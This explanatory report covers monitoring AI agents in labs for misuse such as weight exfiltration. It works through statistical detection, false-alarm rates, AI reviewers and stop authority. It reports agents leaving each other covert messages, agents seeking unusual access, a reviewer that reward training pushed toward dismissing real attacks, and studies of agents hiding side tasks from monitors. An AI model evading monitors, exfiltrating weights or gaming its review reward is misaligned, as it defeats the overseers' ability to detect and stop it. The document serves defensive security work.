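One odd event rarely justifies an alert, so many systems combine evidence from several. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested ways to do this on a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. Each account has a risk *r* between 0 and 1. A new warning sign with weight *w* changes the risk to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*). Two signs of weight 0.5 raise it from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, above the alert threshold of 0.7. The risk halves every six hours if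 nothing else happens. Signs from a rule that fires often count for less, and a rule that fires 90 times a day keeps a tenth of its weight.

When staff could tolerate ten false alarms a day, baselines alone found 7% of the simulated attacks. Combining baselines with well-adjusted rules, and passing some of the risk on to linked accounts and machines, raised that to 71%. A list of known bad patterns found 73%, but with 4,640 false alarms a day.

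Canale calls the good results best cases, because the simulated company logs every system and can link every account to its owner. The same methods did much worse on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where they found a security team's practice attacks only once within the limit of ten false alarms.

### Why a large file helps the defender

Moving a weights file is hard to mistake for ordinary variation because the file is so large. If the agent that normally reads 5 gigabytes a day read the entire two-terabyte file from the earlier example, its total for that day would be about 1,000 standard deviations above average. A lab could set the threshold at 50 standard deviations and almost never get a false alarm from that agent.

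Reading the weights is normal for some machines, though, such as an inference server, which has to load them whenever it starts. Sending them out is more revealing. An inference server normally sends short answers to a few familiar machines, so a large transfer to a new address is unusual in both size and destination. Canale's simulated thefts of weights leave such signs, including a jump in the amount read, an employee's personal job that loads the company's main model, and traffic to a new address. OpenAI is now adding detectors for unusual volumes of data on the outgoing connections it still allows in its research clusters.

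Even a large transfer can go unnoticed if the baseline is too crude. In Canale's simulation, no method that kept false alarms within the limit caught bulk thefts that appeared in only one log. Canale then added a baseline for each account, database table and hour of the day, which caught 29 of 39 such thefts with no extra false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alarms over nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 sudden increases in copying between data centres. Canale designed the added baseline after seeing which thefts the other methods missed, so it may do less well on thefts of another kind.

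A lab also makes large legitimate transfers, such as backing up data or sending a new model to another data centre. These are few and planned, so the lab can check each large transfer against a list of approved ones, which probably works better than using a statistical baseline. This check doesn't help against a rogue internal deployment, where no large file has to leave the lab.

### Why agents are harder to monitor than employees

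Agents are fast and numerous. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries warn that agents can outpace the people who monitor them. Agents' logs are also long and repetitive, so the few important lines are hard to find.

More agents also produce more harmless oddities for the same reviewers to check. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger, the share of attacks that one of the better methods found within ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%. The amount of computation per event hardly changed, so faster computers would not have helped. A lab that runs ten times as many agents with the same security staff should expect a similar problem.

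An agent's normal work is also harder to describe. A payroll clerk does much the same thing every month, but an agent may repair a website in the morning and analyse an experiment in the afternoon. The six agencies add that agents can act differently even when their instructions look identical. An agent that started an hour ago also has no past behaviour to compare its actions with.

If an agent has no history to compare against, a lab can compare it with other agents that do the same kind of work. Similarly, the AI analyst in the research system *ProvAgent* (2026) compares a suspicious item with the most similar known item and with harmless items of the same type. It is told not to treat a difference as a threat unless the difference itself looks suspicious.

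Canale's results suggest that even fairly predictable programs are harder to monitor than people. The best method for detecting attacks involving people found 81% of them, while the best method for detecting attacks through programs' accounts found 58%. AI agents may well be even harder to monitor, because their work varies more.

Baselines go out of date whenever a lab changes its models. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating them at regular intervals and after every model update. But if the recent records already contain misuse, the new baseline will include it as normal behavior. For example, OpenAI's agents started leaving each other messages in the package service in May 2026. A detector trained on June's traffic could have classified those messages as ordinary use of the service. Someone therefore has to check the records for misuse before the lab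 relies on a baseline built from them.

### Misuse that consists of permitted actions

Misuse is hardest to detect when the agent has permission for every action it takes. The six agencies give the example of an agent that installs patches and can write to almost any file. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. No access rule blocks this because the agent has permission to do both. In another of their examples, an attacker misuses a purchasing agent. Because everything happens under a trusted identity, the records look legitimate, which delays discovery.

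An agent that maintains a lab's inference servers raises the same difficulty, because its job may include copying the weights to a new server. An improper copy differs only in that nobody requested it, and the access records may not include requests.

Detection therefore has to take the task into account. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum* requires agencies to monitor each agent continuously, which may include checking that it stays within its permitted scope. This is much easier if the scope is narrow. An agent that only edits the lab's website has no reason to open the weights file, so one attempt is enough for an alert and the lab doesn't need a baseline. Least privilege is usually used to block access, but it also makes misuse easier to recognise.

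Martin and Mercer observe that human insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. A defender can look for agents doing the same. The alert that led OpenAI to stop its tests on July 19 came from unusual calls to its identity system, which manages accounts and permissions. But an agent that already has all the access it needs would not show this behavior.

Unlike an employer monitoring staff, a lab can also read the reasoning an agent writes out as it works. The six agencies recommend flagging any mismatch between what an agent says it intends and what it does. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The agencies also advise comparing agents' reports with system logs, and keeping agents in environments where they cannot write to those logs.

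### False alarms when misuse is rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if misuse is rare enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's agents run a million sessions a day and ten of them involve misuse. A detector that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest sessions would raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real.

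At 15 minutes each, checking the 1,009 daily alerts would take about 250 hours a day, which is the work of more than 30 full-time staff. They would dismiss over a hundred false alerts for every real one, and would probably become less careful.

Suppose the lab has a second signal, which also catches 90% of misuse but wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions. On its own it is worse than the first, with about 10,000 false alarms a day. But if the two signals are independent and the lab only investigates sessions that both flag, the second removes 99% of the first one's false alarms. That leaves about 18 alerts a day, about 8 of them real, which one person can check in an afternoon.

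| When the lab raises an alert | True alerts a day | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Both signals, independent | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| Both signals, when the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Either signal, independent | 10 | 11,000 | 0.1% |

The weak assumption is that the two signals are independent. Suppose the first is an unusual amount of data read and the second is an unusual destination for data sent. An honest agent starting a new research project may well trigger both, because it reads a new dataset and sends the results to a new server. If half of the first signal's false alarms also trigger the second, 500 remain. Two signals are more likely to be independent if they draw on different evidence, such as network traffic and the agent's written reasoning. The six agencies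 recommend several independent monitoring systems that check each other.

Requiring both signals also means missing two of the ten cases instead of one. That may be acceptable for minor misuse but not for theft of the weights, which a lab can't undo. A lab could require both signals for most sessions and only one for sessions that access the weights. With 1,000 such sessions a day, the second signal alone would wrongly flag just ten.

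Nobody knows the true rate of misuse, and it may be far lower than one session in 100,000. If it were one in ten million, the two independent signals together would produce about one real alert and more than 120 false ones every 12 days.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* advises organisations to set and write down tolerances for false alarms and missed cases. Averages are a poor guide to whether a lab is meeting those tolerances. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) points out that frequent, easy cases dominate an average and hide rare, severe failures. In the example, a report that 99.999% of sessions were honest would be correct even on a day when the model took the weights in one of the other ten sessions.

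### AI models as reviewers

Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* argues that if human attention limits how much gets checked, AI models could do much of the checking. Security teams can investigate only as many suspicious events as they have time for, and cheap AI labour would greatly increase that number. An AI reviewer could also rate every command before it runs, instead of the few that a system now sends to a second person. The post is mainly about human insiders, but Redwood Research says the same techniques work when the insider is an untrusted model.

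The cost seems manageable. Canale's reviewers took between one and six seconds per alert and cost between $0.0008 and $0.009. Checking the 1,009 alerts in the example would therefore cost at most about $9 a day. Checking each of the million sessions once would cost between $800 and $9,000. Long sessions would cost more to check, since Canale's reviewers saw at most 25 events per alert.

The reviewers removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also dismissed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that the earlier stages had found. At the same error rates, the reviewers in the example would leave about 100 false alarms and only five or six of the nine real cases. The reviewers missed attacks because they judged real records of them to be harmless, not because they invented evidence.

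Training can make this worse. Canale trained a small model to review alerts without showing it ten of the attack types, and it wrongly dismissed 36% of alerts about those types. After further training by reinforcement learning, the figure was between 43% and 86% in six runs. Canale hypothesises that the reward explains the increase. The model gained 1 point for dismissing a false alarm and lost 1 for dismissing an attack. It gained half a point for passing an attack to a person and nothing for passing on a false alarm. If an alert has probability *p* of being real, dismissing it scores 1 − 2*p* on average and passing it on scores 0.5*p*. Dismissing therefore scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4, even if the alert has a 39% chance of being a real attack. A heavier penalty for dismissing attacks gave mixed results.

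Limiting what the reviewing model may decide worked better. In Canale's final design, the riskiest alerts go straight to people, and the model can close the others only if it is at least 90% confident. Of 127 attacks that the earlier stages found, 102 reached people whatever the model concluded. The model wrongly closed none of the other 25, and still cut false alarms from about 18 a day to 6. In a second set of simulations, it wrongly closed 4 of 23. These rules can't recover attacks that the earlier stages miss, and the whole system found only 17% of attacks of types it had not been adjusted for. An AI model copying its own weights might be one of those unfamiliar types.

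A reviewer may also be untrustworthy. Redwood Research's post sets aside sabotage by the reviewing models, and says a lab worried about this would need further measures, mostly sting operations. For example, staff could stage a theft to see whether the reviewer reports it. Another copy of the agent's own model would make a poor reviewer, just as it would make a poor second approver.

Labs can use an older or weaker model that they trust more as the reviewer, but it will probably be less accurate. METR had agents attempt a second task alongside their assigned one, while another model tried to spot it. The reviewer's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. This is a problem for labs because their newest model most needs review, and no trusted model can match it. Redwood Research is "very unsure" whether its proposals would radically reduce risk overall, though it expects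 that powerful AI could make it much harder for insiders to take large amounts of data.

### Time and authority to stop a run

An alert helps only if somebody reads it in time and can stop the agent. In the Hugging Face incident, staff traced an alert to the right test but did not stop the test, so better detection alone would not have been enough. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to have ways to interrupt or halt agents as well as alerts about them.

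OpenAI is now defining who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. The staff who receive its most severe alerts can end the experiment themselves. OpenAI is also building tools to stop every test of a given type at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

Without a limit on outbound data, even a quick human response may come too late. A two-terabyte file could leave over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes, which is less than OpenAI's 30-minute target for notifying staff. Detection can also lag, as in Canale's simulation, where systems that queued records at busy times missed no attacks but fell hours behind.

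Automatic pauses would save time, and false alarms matter less for a pause than for an investigation. In the illustrative example, pausing every session that the first detector flags would interrupt about 1,000 legitimate sessions a day, or one in a thousand. This is a minor nuisance for short tasks. Pausing a large training run by mistake could waste a lot of expensive computing time, so a lab might leave that decision to a person who is always on call. The lab should immediately pause any session that tries to send weights to an unapproved destination, and then investigate it.
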